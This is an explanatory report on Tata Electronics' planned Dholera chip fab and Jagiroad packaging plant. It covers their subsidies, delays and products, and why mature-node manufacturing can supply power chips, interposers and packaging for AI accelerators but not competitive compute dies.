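# Tata Electronics' chip plants and India's access to AI hardware

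## Tata's two plants and the parts of an AI accelerator

Tata Electronics is an Indian electronics manufacturer wholly owned by Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata Group. It assembles iPhones for Apple and is building two semiconductor plants. The plant at Dholera, in the western state of Gujarat, is a fab, a factory that makes circuits on silicon wafers. The other, at Jagiroad in the north-eastern state of Assam, will package and test chips.

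India has many chip designers but has never had a large commercial fab, and it imports AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are examples. Whether Tata's plants could reduce India's reliance on imports depends first on what each plant will produce and when, and on what goes into an accelerator.

### What each plant will make

The India Semiconductor Mission (ISM), a government body, runs the programme that subsidises both plants. The figures below come from *Investments*, ISM's list of approved projects. A crore is ten million, and Tata converts ₹91,000 crore to about $11 billion.

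| | Dholera, Gujarat | Jagiroad, Assam |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | ₹91,526 crore | ₹27,120 crore |
| Full capacity | 50,000 wafer starts a month | 15,600 million units a year |
| Technology | 28nm to 110nm, on 300mm wafers | Wire-bond, flip-chip, integrated system in package |
| Products | Power-management chips, logic, display drivers | QFN, QFP, TSOP, TO, wire-bond BGA, flip-chip BGA and system-in-package |
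| Markets | Phones, cars, consumer electronics, communications, screens | Cars, electric vehicles, consumer electronics, telecoms, phones |

The nanometre figures in the Dholera column are process nodes, or generations of chip manufacturing. A smaller number means denser and more efficient circuits, though it no longer measures the size of any one feature. Accelerators use leading-edge nodes, roughly 5nm and below. All the nodes on Dholera's list are mature, which here means 28nm or older. A wafer start is one blank disc of silicon entering the production line, and each disc yields many dies, the individual chips before packaging. The listed power-management chips regulate the voltages inside a device, and the display drivers control a screen's pixels.

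Tata is licensing these processes from Powerchip Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (PSMC), a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). Under an agreement that Tata Electronics (2024) announced in September 2024, PSMC licenses a range of technologies to Tata, helps design and build the fab, and provides engineering support to get the processes running there. PSMC's own fabs can produce the equivalent of 2.1 million 300mm wafers a year. Dholera would start 600,000 a year at full capacity, making it a large plant even by PSMC's standards.

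In the same announcement, Tata calls Dholera an "AI-enabled" fab, which refers to factory automation that uses machine learning, not to the chips the factory makes. Tata also names AI among the markets for Dholera's chips, and high-performance computing logic among the products. The government used similar language when it approved the fab in February 2024, promising "High performance compute chips with 28 nm technology" on PMIndia, the Prime Minister's official website. In its project list, ISM writes only "logic" and doesn't give AI as an application for either Tata plant. The only project on the list with AI computing among its applications is another company's glass-packaging plant in the eastern state of Odisha.

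Jagiroad is an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) plant. It will take dies from other firms' fabs, and perhaps one day from Dholera, enclose them, add external electrical connections and check that they work. In wire-bonding, a machine runs fine metal wires from the die to contacts around it. In flip-chip packaging, a machine turns the die over and solders it face down through a grid of tiny bumps, which allows more connections and makes them shorter. An integrated system in package puts several dies or components in one housing. The package types in the table range from TO, a simple housing often used for single transistors, to flip-chip BGA, in which the die sits on a small board with a grid of solder balls underneath. Many computer processors come in flip-chip BGA packages.

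The plant's annual capacity is 15.6 billion units, based on 48 million units a day for 325 days. That is nearly twice the combined capacity of the eight other projects whose output ISM counts in units. But units are a crude measure, since a transistor worth a few rupees counts the same as a processor.

### How much the government pays

ISM covers half of a fab's eligible project cost, whatever the node. It also covers half of a packaging plant's capital expenditure, under terms set out in PMIndia's *Cabinet approves modifications in programme for development of semiconductors*. At Jagiroad, that would be at most about ₹13,560 crore.

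ISM pays the subsidy as the company spends on the project, even if the plant has not yet made any chips. The electronics ministry's *Guidelines for Modified Scheme for setting up of Semiconductor Fabs in India* (2023) set out the procedure. The company first deposits its share of an instalment in a dedicated bank account, and ISM then pays in the matching share (officially, *pari passu*). The company may spend the deposits only on the approved project. From the second instalment onwards, it must also report its progress on buildings, equipment and technology transfer. Eligible costs include land, clean rooms, machinery, research and technology licences, as long as the company spends the money within six years of approval.

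Half of the eligible cost is much less than half of the headline cost. ISM and Tata signed their agreement for Dholera on 5 March 2025. SCC Online, a legal news site, put the agreement's value at ₹33,978 crore in a notice about the law firm that advised ISM. That is about 37% of the headline cost of ₹91,526 crore. If the sum is exactly half of the eligible cost, roughly ₹23,600 crore of the project falls outside the scheme.

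Gujarat adds 40% to central capital assistance and subsidises a plant's electricity for ten years, according to GSEM's *Gujarat Semiconductor Policy*. If the 40% applied to the whole ISM grant, it would be worth about ₹13,600 crore and would raise the public share of Dholera's cost to around 52%. These estimates are based on the state's general policy, and Tata's actual terms may differ.

The central government's subsidy rate is the same at every node, so starting on an older process does not in itself reduce Tata's percentage. A second fab would receive a lower rate, because the successor programme covers 40% of eligible capital expenditure for new silicon fabs (India Semiconductor Mission, *SEMICON 2.0*).

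### A timetable that moved

Tata originally aimed to begin commercial production at Dholera by the end of 2026. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the fab would start mainly on the 90nm process. TrendForce's *Tata’s India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026) relays that report and notes that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected commercial operations in mid-2028, about eighteen months later than the original target.

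Tata disputed that it had scaled back its plans. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had always planned to start with 55nm and 90nm and add 28nm later. PSMC said that technology transfers usually begin with more mature nodes. But in Tata Sons' annual report for the year to March 2025, the group's chairman, Natarajan Chandrasekaran, had described 28nm as the starting point of its semiconductor journey, according to Outlook Business.

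Older evidence supports part of Tata's account. A September 2024 domain-b news item, *Tata Electronics, PSMC sign tech transfer agreement for Gujarat chip project*, already listed 28nm, 40nm, 55nm, 90nm and 110nm as Dholera's portfolio, so the older nodes are not a late addition. But the list gives no order, and Tata's reply about the order is hard to reconcile with its own chairman's words. The order matters because manufacturers use 90nm for industrial equipment and cars, while 28nm chips also go into smartphones and communications equipment and sell into a more valuable market. If mid-2028 is the date for 90nm, 28nm will come later still.

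The Dholera fab is still under construction. Tata says the work is at an advanced stage and on track, according to Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026), published on 3 December. In May 2026, ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, agreed to supply technology for the fab. Vaishnaw's most recent forecast, reported in Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026), is that the fab will likely produce its first wafer in 2028. New fabs generally need months of test runs between the first wafer and commercial production, so this schedule leaves little time to reach commercial output by the middle of that year.

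Tata's deals with prospective customers for the fab are at an early stage. Tata and Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, are preparing to produce Nexperia's MOSFETs (transistors that switch power) at Dholera. L&T Semiconductor, an Indian chip designer, has agreed only to explore working with Tata on fabrication and packaging.

Jagiroad is much closer to opening. In June 2026 Assam's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, promised exports of about 48 million chips a day from November, as the news agency IANS reported in *Assam to Export 48 Million Chips Daily from November* (2026). That was implausible, because 48 million a day is the plant's full capacity and packaging plants take time to reach theirs. By early October Sarma was saying only that the first clean room was complete, pilot production had begun, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi would probably open the plant in December or January, according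 to The Sentinel's *PM Modi Likely to Inaugurate Jagiroad Semiconductor Plant in December* (2026). As of early December, the plant appears not to have opened or shipped chips in volume.

Other Indian packaging projects have overtaken Tata's. Three of the 12 semiconductor projects the central government had approved were in commercial production by July, according to Prokerala's *5 semiconductor plants likely to be operational in India by 2026 end* (2026). Kumar (2026) reported in *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units* that two more plants, neither of them Tata's, joined them in September.

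### How an accelerator comes together

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Google begin designing an accelerator by describing its circuit in code. Software from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence then turns that description into a layout of billions of transistors. The layout has to follow the design rules of one process at one foundry, so the designer cannot send the same file to a different fab. Neither of Tata's plants is involved in this step.

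The foundry then makes the compute die, which does the arithmetic. For most accelerators the foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. It spends months building up the circuit layer by layer, coating the wafer, printing a pattern on it with light and etching away what the pattern leaves exposed. The largest compute dies are about 800 square millimetres, close to the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so a 300mm wafer holds only about sixty. Tata's Dholera fab will make logic chips on 300mm wafers, so in principle making compute dies is its most direct way into AI accelerators.

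Ordinary memory cannot supply data to an accelerator's compute die fast enough, so accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of thinned memory dies connected by vertical wires through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Dholera's product list does not include memory.

The HBM stacks sit beside the compute die, and each needs more than a thousand data connections to it. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wiring that dense. The dies can instead be connected through an interposer, a thin layer, often of silicon, that lies under all of them, or through a bridge, a sliver of silicon that spans only the gap between two neighbouring dies. Joining dies in one package through such dense connections is called advanced packaging. TSMC does much of this work for accelerators, Intel has its own bridge technology, and large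 OSAT firms such as ASE and Amkor also offer advanced packaging. A silicon interposer is mostly wiring and doesn't need the smallest transistors, so a mature-node fab like Dholera could in principle make one. Jagiroad, Tata's packaging plant, might then place the dies on it.

The assembled dies then go onto a package substrate, a small multilayer board of resin and copper. It links the very fine connections above it to the larger, more widely spaced solder balls that attach the package to a circuit board. An OSAT plant normally buys substrates from specialists such as Japan's Ibiden and Taiwan's Unimicron, mounts the chips and tests the result. Jagiroad's flip-chip BGA packages have the same basic structure in a simpler form, so Tata could also enter the AI accelerator supply chain through mounting and final testing.

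Today's accelerators can draw a kilowatt or more of power at less than one volt, which means a current of over a thousand amperes. Banks of power chips around the package step the supply down from a higher voltage and adjust it as the workload changes. These chips generally come from mature nodes, and suppliers include Infineon, Renesas and Monolithic Power Systems. Power-management chips are on Dholera's list, and Jagiroad could package them.

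Manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the accelerators into servers, often eight to a machine or several dozen to a rack. A server also contains general-purpose processors, networking chips, storage, cooling, and many small chips that run fans, read temperatures and manage start-up. Tata plans to make microcontrollers, which are small chips of this kind, at Dholera, and could package them at Jagiroad.

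The last step is the data centre, where a cloud company or other operator connects thousands of servers and supplies them with electricity and cooling. Tata's two plants contribute to this step only through chips already inside the machines. Most Indian users first get access to an accelerator through a data centre, since a start-up or university is far more likely to rent time on an accelerator than to buy one.

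## Why Dholera cannot make the compute chip

Dholera cannot make a compute die that competes with today's. At 28nm, the same number of transistors takes up seven to ten times as much silicon, and the same arithmetic uses several times as much electricity. The gap is far wider at 90nm, where the fab will reportedly start. A mature-node fab can still make an AI accelerator. Google put a 28nm one into its data centres in 2015, and it worked well.

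### What a smaller node changes

Four of Nvidia's largest chips show how much more fits on a die as the node shrinks.

| Chip | Year | Process | Transistors | Die area | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G80 | 2006 | 90nm | 681 million | 484 mm² | 1.4 million |
| GM200 | 2015 | 28nm | 8 billion | 601 mm² | 13 million |
| H100 | 2022 | 4nm class | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98 million |
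| B200 | 2024 | 4nm class | 208 billion | two dies, about 800 mm² each | about 130 million |

The B200's area is an estimate. The chip belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the H100 to the earlier Hopper generation. Both use TSMC's 4nm technology, according to the American think tank IFP.

A designer at 28nm cannot make up the difference with a bigger die, because a single exposure can cover at most 858 mm². A die of that size would hold about 11 billion transistors at the GM200's density and only 1.2 billion at the G80's. Matching the transistor count of one H100 would take ten GM200s or 117 G80s. The American company Cerebras avoids the limit by keeping a whole wafer as one chip, but youngju.dev (2026) lists even that chip as a TSMC 5nm product.

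A smaller node also saves energy. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a capacitance, which takes energy that rises with the capacitance and the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors have less capacitance and can run at somewhat lower voltages. *Defying Moore*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that a circuit moved from 12nm to 5nm needs 43% of its original power and 22% of its original area. At 3nm, the area falls to 14% of the original, but the power stays at 43%.

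The node has much less effect on the energy used to move data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts one 16-bit calculation at roughly 150 femtojoules and reading one bit from external memory at about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it.

### Google's 28nm accelerator

Google's first TPU shows how much a specialised design can gain on a mature node. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a 28nm chip that only ran finished models (inference) and did not train them. It did most of its arithmetic in a grid of 65,536 small multipliers for 8-bit integers. On Google's own workloads, it was 15 to 30 times faster than the Nvidia K80, a GPU also made at 28nm.

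The table compares the TPU with the B200 in 8-bit integer arithmetic, using Nvidia's specifications. The B200 is no longer Nvidia's newest design, but according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, its Blackwell generation grew to account for most new spending on AI chips.

| | First TPU | B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 92 trillion | about 4,500 trillion | 49 |
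| Rated power | 75 W | about 1,000 W | 13 |
| Operations per joule | 1.2 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 3.7 |
| Memory capacity | 8.6 GB | about 180 GB | 21 |
| Memory bandwidth | 34 GB/s | about 8,000 GB/s | 235 |

The TPU's die was at most about 330 mm², so the B200 has roughly five times as much silicon. It also does about ten times as much arithmetic per square millimetre, which is close to the difference in transistor density between the GM200 and the B200. The newer node can therefore explain about a tenfold gain in speed, and the rest comes from using more silicon.

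The largest ratio in the table, memory bandwidth, has little to do with the node of the compute die. The TPU used ordinary server memory, while the B200 has HBM beside its compute dies. This matters for text generation, because to produce each token (a word or part of one) the chip has to read all the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. For one user at a time, this sets a ceiling:

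tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights

A model with 7 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 7 GB and fits in the memory of either chip. The TPU can generate at most about 5 tokens a second with it, and the B200 about 1,140.

The TPU's arithmetic could go much faster. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 14 billion in all, so 92 trillion operations a second would be enough for about 6,600 tokens. If the TPU had the B200's memory, it could in principle serve a single user just as fast. A 28nm chip can use HBM, and AMD sold a 28nm graphics card with an early version of it in 2015. Jouppi and colleagues found that memory also limited four of their six test applications, and they calculated that the K80's faster memory alone would have tripled the TPU's speed.

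The node matters once many people use the model at the same time. A data centre can read the weights once for a whole batch of users, but the arithmetic grows with every user. A TPU with the B200's memory would reach its arithmetic limit at about six users, and the B200 at about 280. These are upper limits because they leave out the memory traffic for each user's conversation. Commercial services depend on large batches, and training also needs a lot of arithmetic.

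### What an old node costs

The best-known estimate of cost by node is in *AI Chips*, by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, published in April 2020 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Khan and Mann take a hypothetical 5nm processor of 610 mm² with 90.7 billion transistors and estimate what it would cost at older nodes with the same number of transistors, using as much silicon as needed. They assume that the designer sells five million units. The last row of the table adds three years of electricity to the cost of production.

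| | 90nm | 28nm | 16/12nm | 7nm | 5nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a wafer | $1,650 | $2,891 | $3,984 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Foundry price per processor | $2,433 | $453 | $331 | $233 | $238 |
| Design, packaging and testing | $1,445 | $287 | $247 | $188 | $188 |
| Electricity per year | $9,667 | $2,320 | $622 | $242 | $194 |
| Total over three years | $32,879 | $7,700 | $2,444 | $1,147 | $1,008 |

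A 28nm processor costs nearly eight times as much as a 5nm one to make and run for three years, and a 90nm processor costs about 33 times as much. At 90nm, each processor would use about one and a half wafers. Electricity makes up 90% of the 28nm total, so cheaper wafers would barely lower it.

The wafer prices are the weakest part of the model. Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, objected that CSET had misread how TSMC writes off its equipment, which made 90nm wafers look too cheap and 5nm wafers too expensive. Jones sells a competing cost model, but the criticism is specific, and correcting the error would make old nodes look even worse. An estimate by Google's Milind Shah, reported in *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, is more favorable to old nodes because it shows the cost per transistor flat or rising since 28nm. But even if a 5nm processor cost as much to produce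 as a 28nm one, the 28nm version would still be almost six times as expensive after three years.

The energy figures matter more, and they may overstate the disadvantage of 28nm. The model assumes that a 28nm processor uses 12 times as much electricity as a 5nm one, but the B200 gets only 3.7 times as many operations per joule as the TPU. That comparison favours the TPU, which did one narrow job, while the B200 also handles training and has to power its HBM. Replacing 12 with 3.7 would make the total cost at 28nm about three times that at 5nm. A fair range for the cost ratio is therefore three to eight, and the low end requires a very specialised chip.

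*Defying Moore* makes the strongest case for older nodes. Its model divides a chip's running time into shares limited by memory bandwidth (*r*<sub>bw</sub>), arithmetic (*r*<sub>c</sub>) and delays (*r*<sub>l</sub>), and divides each share by the speedup (*s*) that a newer node gives it:

speedup = 1 ÷ (*r*<sub>bw</sub>/*s*<sub>bw</sub> + *r*<sub>c</sub>/*s*<sub>c</sub> + *r*<sub>l</sub>/*s*<sub>l</sub>)

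Going from 12nm to 3nm makes the arithmetic 14.5 times faster but does not shorten the time spent on memory, so large language models run at most 2.9 times faster overall. According to the article, a specialised 12nm design could also beat Nvidia's H100. These findings help Dholera's case only to a limited extent, because 12nm is already more advanced than any process Tata has licensed. At 28nm the arithmetic would be slower and take up more of the running time, so the gap with 3nm would be wider.

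### Could many old chips replace a few new ones?

In March 2025 the most powerful AI supercomputer was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 AI chips and a power demand of about 300 MW, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If all its chips were H100s, each capable of about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, matching them would take about 4.3 million first-generation TPUs.

Dholera could make that many chips in about two weeks at full capacity with perfect yields, since a 300mm wafer holds nearly 180 dies of the TPU's size. Powering them would be a bigger problem. The chips alone would draw about 325 MW. Google's test servers were rated at 861 W for every four TPUs, so the complete servers would draw around 930 MW, three times what Colossus needs.

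But those TPUs could not train models, which is Colossus's main job. Training generally uses floating-point numbers, and the TPU's grid handles only integers. Jouppi and colleagues cite an estimate that a 16-bit floating-point multiplier takes six times the area and energy of an 8-bit integer one. If the whole chip scaled that way, the replacement would need about 13 million chips and nearly a gigawatt of power, excluding their servers.

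Splitting the work also creates more traffic between chips. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates that sending a bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules and sending it off the chip takes 1 to 10. The network would have to keep millions of chips synchronized, with some failing at any given time.

The arithmetic above suggests that developing cutting-edge AI on older chips is better described as ruinously expensive than as "virtually impossible", as CSET calls it. A government cut off from every foreign supplier might still pay for it, but India can buy modern accelerators, so it has little reason to.

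Companies have used each generation of chips to train frontier models for roughly four years, according to IFP. But Nvidia was already replacing its 28nm GPUs in 2016, and Epoch AI calculates that performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. A 28nm accelerator from Dholera would fall further behind with every year of delay.

### What 28nm can do

Google's TPU ran search ranking and translation models with 5 million to 100 million weights. Models of that size can still recognise a spoken command, spot a person in a camera image or detect a failing motor. Chips for these jobs sit inside the device, serve one user and have to be cheap. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *AI Chips 2023-2033* notes that they therefore have less need for leading-edge nodes.

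A mature node can be the better choice for some chips. Many small controllers keep their software in flash memory on the same die, which is hard to build on the newest processes. Renesas, STMicroelectronics and Infineon offer this at 28nm, according to EmbeddedRelated. A set of masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern, also costs less, at about $1.2 million for 28nm and $10.5 million for 7nm. That difference matters to an Indian start-up that expects to sell a few hundred thousand smart cameras. A camera chip made at Dholera would be an AI product, but it would not help a researcher who needs to train a large model.

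### What 7nm would take

Tata cannot reach 7nm by fine-tuning its 28nm process, because the two use different transistors. A 28nm transistor is flat, with the gate that switches it on top. Below about 20nm, a flat transistor leaks too much current, so manufacturers use a FinFET, in which the channel stands up as a fin and the gate wraps around three sides. In the newest 2nm processes, the gate surrounds the channel completely. Each change requires new materials, new manufacturing steps and years of work to raise yields.

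A fab can make 7nm chips with the deep-ultraviolet lithography machines used for 28nm, by printing the finest layers in several passes. At 5nm, TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes. *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* reports up to 14 EUV layers at 5nm, and one machine per layer for every 45,000 wafers a month. A 5nm fab of Dholera's size would need about 16 machines, which would cost nearly $2 billion at the 2020 price of $120 million each.

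Tata would also need a new licensor, because 28nm is the most advanced process in its partnership with PSMC. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make chips at 5nm or below in large volumes outside China, and none has offered India a licence for those processes. A newcomer can get the technology from another company, as Japan's Rapidus has done. It is developing a 2nm process with technology from IBM, backed by very large state subsidies.

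A fab for advanced chips would also cost more than Dholera, which will cost about $11 billion for 50,000 wafers a month. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* puts the capital cost of the same capacity at about $16 billion for 5nm and $28–30 billion for 2nm. According to EmbeddedRelated, established foundries pay for a new node largely from the profits of the previous two, but Tata has no earlier nodes. It would also have to persuade customers to trust an unproven fab with their most expensive designs.

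In July 2026 India's cabinet approved a new round of chip subsidies worth ₹1,27,500 crore (about $13.3 billion). PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0* lists six areas for the money: chip design, machines and materials, more fabs, packaging, research and training. It places more advanced nodes under research, to be developed with centres in India and abroad. It sets no date for any node below 28nm and names no company to build one.

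The new money goes only to new investments, as 凤凰网科技's *印度本土芯片梦受挫* (2026) reports in a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Dholera as already planned therefore gets none of it. A second, more advanced fab could qualify for the 40% rate. On a $16 billion 5nm fab, that would be $6.4 billion, nearly half the budget for all six areas.

### Designed in India, made in Taiwan

India is much closer to the leading edge in chip design than in manufacturing. Its first centres for 3nm chip design opened in Noida and Bengaluru in 2025, according to Deccan Herald's *Major milestone for tech manufacturing ambition*. But a foreign foundry still has to make these chips, because redesigning them for 28nm would lose most of their performance.

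One example is C-DAC's AUM processor, which the Indian government's computing research agency intends for Indian supercomputers. It is a general-purpose processor, not an AI accelerator, but it needs similar manufacturing, including HBM in the package. In 2024 the Indian design firm MosChip and Japan's Socionext announced that they were designing it for TSMC's 5nm process.

An Indian accelerator would need the same foundries. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026) reports that advanced nodes remain in short supply, with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom driving demand. TSMC has raised its wafer prices by more than 5%. An Indian owner of a chip design would have a say over what the chip does and who may buy it, but would still have to compete with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for wafers.

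## Supporting chips and packaging as a way into AI hardware

An accelerator needs many chips besides its compute die, and many of them are made on mature nodes. PSMC, which is licensing its processes to Tata, already sells such chips for AI hardware, so Dholera could plausibly do the same. Packaging whole accelerators at Jagiroad would be a much bigger step, because the packages on the plant's product list are far simpler.

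### Mature-node chips that AI systems use

Power-management chips are the closest match with Dholera's plans. PSMC's chairman, Frank Huang, says the company has entered Nvidia's supply chain indirectly through these chips and gallium nitride products, according to TrendForce's *PSMC Reportedly Secures Intel EMIB Certification for Silicon Capacitors* (2026). PSMC presumably makes chips for power-chip companies, which sell to the firms that build Nvidia's systems. Gallium nitride switches high voltages with smaller losses than silicon, but it isn't on Dholera's list. Demand is strong, and PSMC raised its foundry prices by about 10–15% in July 2026. Zeng had already reported increases of up to 10% at some foundries in March.

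A silicon capacitor stores a little charge close to the processor. When many circuits switch on at once, the current jumps faster than the power chips on the board can respond, and the voltage dips. A capacitor inside the package supplies the extra current until they catch up. Intel has certified PSMC's capacitors for EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), its method of joining dies in one package. PSMC is now the only supplier of the key silicon capacitors for EMIB-T, the newest version, according to TrendForce's *PSMC Reportedly Becomes Intel’s Exclusive EMIB Silicon Capacitor Supplier* (2026). PSMC's existing capacity is fully booked, and for the second half of 2027 it plans 8,000–10,000 wafers a month at 300mm, plus 5,000 at 200mm.

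PSMC also makes interposers, the layers that carry wiring between dies, for TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) packages. UMC, a Taiwanese rival, doubled its interposer capacity to 6,000 wafers a month in 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024). UMC also makes EMIB's silicon bridges at 300mm fabs in Taiwan and Singapore.

Interposers use far more silicon than bridges. TSMC's largest CoWoS interposers in volume production cover 5.5 times the area of a single lithography exposure, or about 4,700 mm², so a 300mm wafer holds only about ten. A wafer could hold about 1,200 bridges the size of one of Intel's test bridges, which measures 3 mm by 18 mm. At ten bridges per package, 1,000 wafers a month would supply about 120,000 packages, before losses. A new fab could therefore win a large share of the bridge market and still use very little of its capacity.

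This is still a small business for PSMC. Its "3D AI Foundry" work brings in about 5% of revenue, and the company wants to raise that share to 20% within three years. Five percent of its second-quarter revenue of NT$17.29 billion would be less than NT$0.9 billion. Memory brought in more than half of that quarter's revenue.

### Has Tata licensed them?

No public document appears to settle this. Tata Electronics described the licence only as covering a "broad portfolio of technologies". Neither its announcement nor the India Semiconductor Mission's project list mentions interposers, bridges or silicon capacitors.

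A licence for 28nm logic wouldn't give Tata everything it needs to make these supporting chips. An interposer needs through-silicon vias, which are holes etched deep into the wafer and filled with copper, and the wafer then has to be ground thin enough to expose the copper. High-density capacitors often need deep trenches with very thin insulating coatings. Tata would have to buy extra machines and learn extra steps, but none of these requires a leading-edge node.

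PSMC might have a reason to share the work, because it is short of space. It has sold its newest fab, at Tongluo, to the American memory maker Micron and is looking for more room to make capacitors. A tenth of Dholera's planned capacity would be 5,000 wafers a month, nearly as much as UMC's entire interposer capacity in 2024.

The timing is poor, though, because PSMC wants its extra capacity in 2027 and Dholera's first wafer is likely in 2028. TrendForce (2026) expects the severe shortage of this kind of packaging to start easing slightly by 2027. PSMC may also prefer to keep its most promising business in Taiwan.

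### How a CoWoS or EMIB package comes together

CoWoS assembly begins with the interposer:

1. A foundry makes a wafer of interposers, with fine wiring on top and vias running down into the silicon.
2. A machine places tested compute dies and HBM stacks on each interposer, lining up thousands of tiny solder bumps.
3. Heat melts the solder to join the parts, and epoxy fills the gaps beneath and around them.
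4. The assembler grinds the back of the wafer to expose the vias, adds larger bumps and cuts the wafer into modules.
5. Each module goes onto a package substrate, gets its lid and solder balls, and goes through final testing.

Intel (2026) describes a similar sequence for Foveros, its own interposer-based method. CoWoS comes in several versions, including CoWoS-S, which has a full silicon interposer, and CoWoS-L, which uses small silicon bridges for the densest connections.

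The last step is the most open to outsiders. TSMC has been sending more of its on-substrate work to Taiwan's ASE, the largest OSAT company, according to Zeng. This step would be a more realistic entry point for Jagiroad than the whole process.

EMIB replaces the large interposer with small bridges that the substrate maker embeds in the substrate. The assembler then places the compute dies and HBM stacks over them. In EMIB-T, vias through the bridge also carry power straight up to the dies. Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) report Intel's claim that this cuts voltage loss by 68–80% in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*. They expect Google to use EMIB-T in a future TPU.

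EMIB may suit a newcomer better than CoWoS, because the assembler can buy substrates with the bridges already inside. ASE says it could do this for EMIB-T customers. But the substrates are hard to make. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) reports that Unimicron is working towards an initial yield of only about 50%.

### How far Jagiroad is from this

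In the table, the bump spacing for EMIB-T comes from Ahmad and colleagues, and the sizes and yields come from TrendForce. The other figures are typical of the industry, since Tata hasn't published figures for Jagiroad.

| | Wire-bond | Ordinary flip-chip | EMIB-T | CoWoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Wires, mostly at the die's edge | Bumps 100 µm or more apart | Bumps about 36 µm apart over the bridges | Bumps about 40 µm apart |
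| Bumps per mm² | none | up to 100 | about 770 | about 600 |
| Area for dies | Usually one small die | Usually one die, at most 858 mm² | About 6,900 mm², expected in 2026 | About 4,700 mm², in volume production |
| Base | Metal frame or small board | Multilayer substrate | Substrate with bridges inside | Interposer on a substrate |
| Assembly yield | Usually above 99% | Usually above 99% | Near 90% | Above 98% |

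Large packages also bend as they heat and cool, because silicon and the substrate expand by different amounts. A slight bend can pull some bumps apart and press others together. Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in a 240 mm square sample that Intel displayed at a conference in 2026. They add that tiny errors in the solder or placement become much more likely to ruin a package at bump spacings below 25 µm.

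Failures are expensive because the assembler is handling other companies' finished dies, and often can't recover them. If the contents of a package are worth *V* and the assembly yield is *y*, the loss per good package is:

loss = *V* × (1 − *y*) ÷ *y*

If the compute dies and HBM in one package are worth $5,000, the loss for each good package is about $100 at TSMC's yield of 98% and about $560 at 90%. A plant with a 90% yield would have to charge roughly $450 less than TSMC to make up for the ruined parts, and cheaper Indian labour is unlikely to save that much. For a microcontroller worth a dollar, a 90% yield would cost 11 cents. Bad EMIB substrates waste less money if the maker catches them before anyone attaches the dies.

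Jagiroad would also enter a very large industry. TSMC's CoWoS capacity could reach 120,000–140,000 wafers a month in 2026, with another 50,000–60,000 from its OSAT partners, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, relays market talk of further growth at TSMC alone. A pilot line in Assam handling 1,000 wafers a month would add about half a percent to the combined 2026 capacity of TSMC and its partners.

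Money is less of an obstacle to building an advanced packaging plant than a leading-edge fab. NITI Aayog's *Future of India’s Semiconductor Industry* (2026), a roadmap from the Indian government's policy think tank, puts the cost of a globally competitive packaging plant at hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with more than $15 billion for a 3nm fab. But India is short of people with the skills to run an advanced packaging plant, according to the same roadmap.

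### What Tata's partners have promised

Intel is the obvious partner, since it owns EMIB and already has packaging plants in Malaysia. In December 2025 Intel and Tata signed a memorandum of understanding. According to Evertiq's *Tata partners with Intel to advance silicon, compute ecosystem*, they "intend to explore" making and packaging Intel products for local markets at Tata's plants, and collaborating on advanced packaging in India. The announcement does not specify volumes, dates or investment.

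Some coverage made Intel's arrangement with Tata sound firmer than it was. The headline of TrendForce's *Intel Emerges as Key Customer for Tata’s $14B Chip Fab* (2025) calls Intel a key customer, but the article, citing Reuters, calls it only a "potential customer". Tata Group's *Building India’s Semiconductor Backbone* (2026), which lists partnerships up to May 2026, still uses the verb "explore" for the arrangement.

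Besi, a Dutch maker of chip assembly machines, signed a memorandum with Tata in September 2026. Evertiq's *Tata Electronics partners with Besi to strengthen packaging capabilities* (2026) reports that Tata will use Besi's advanced packaging equipment and that the companies will assess ways to support it locally. Besi will also "evaluate" training for Tata's staff. This is useful preparation, but the announcement doesn't give the number of machines or a date for an advanced packaging line.

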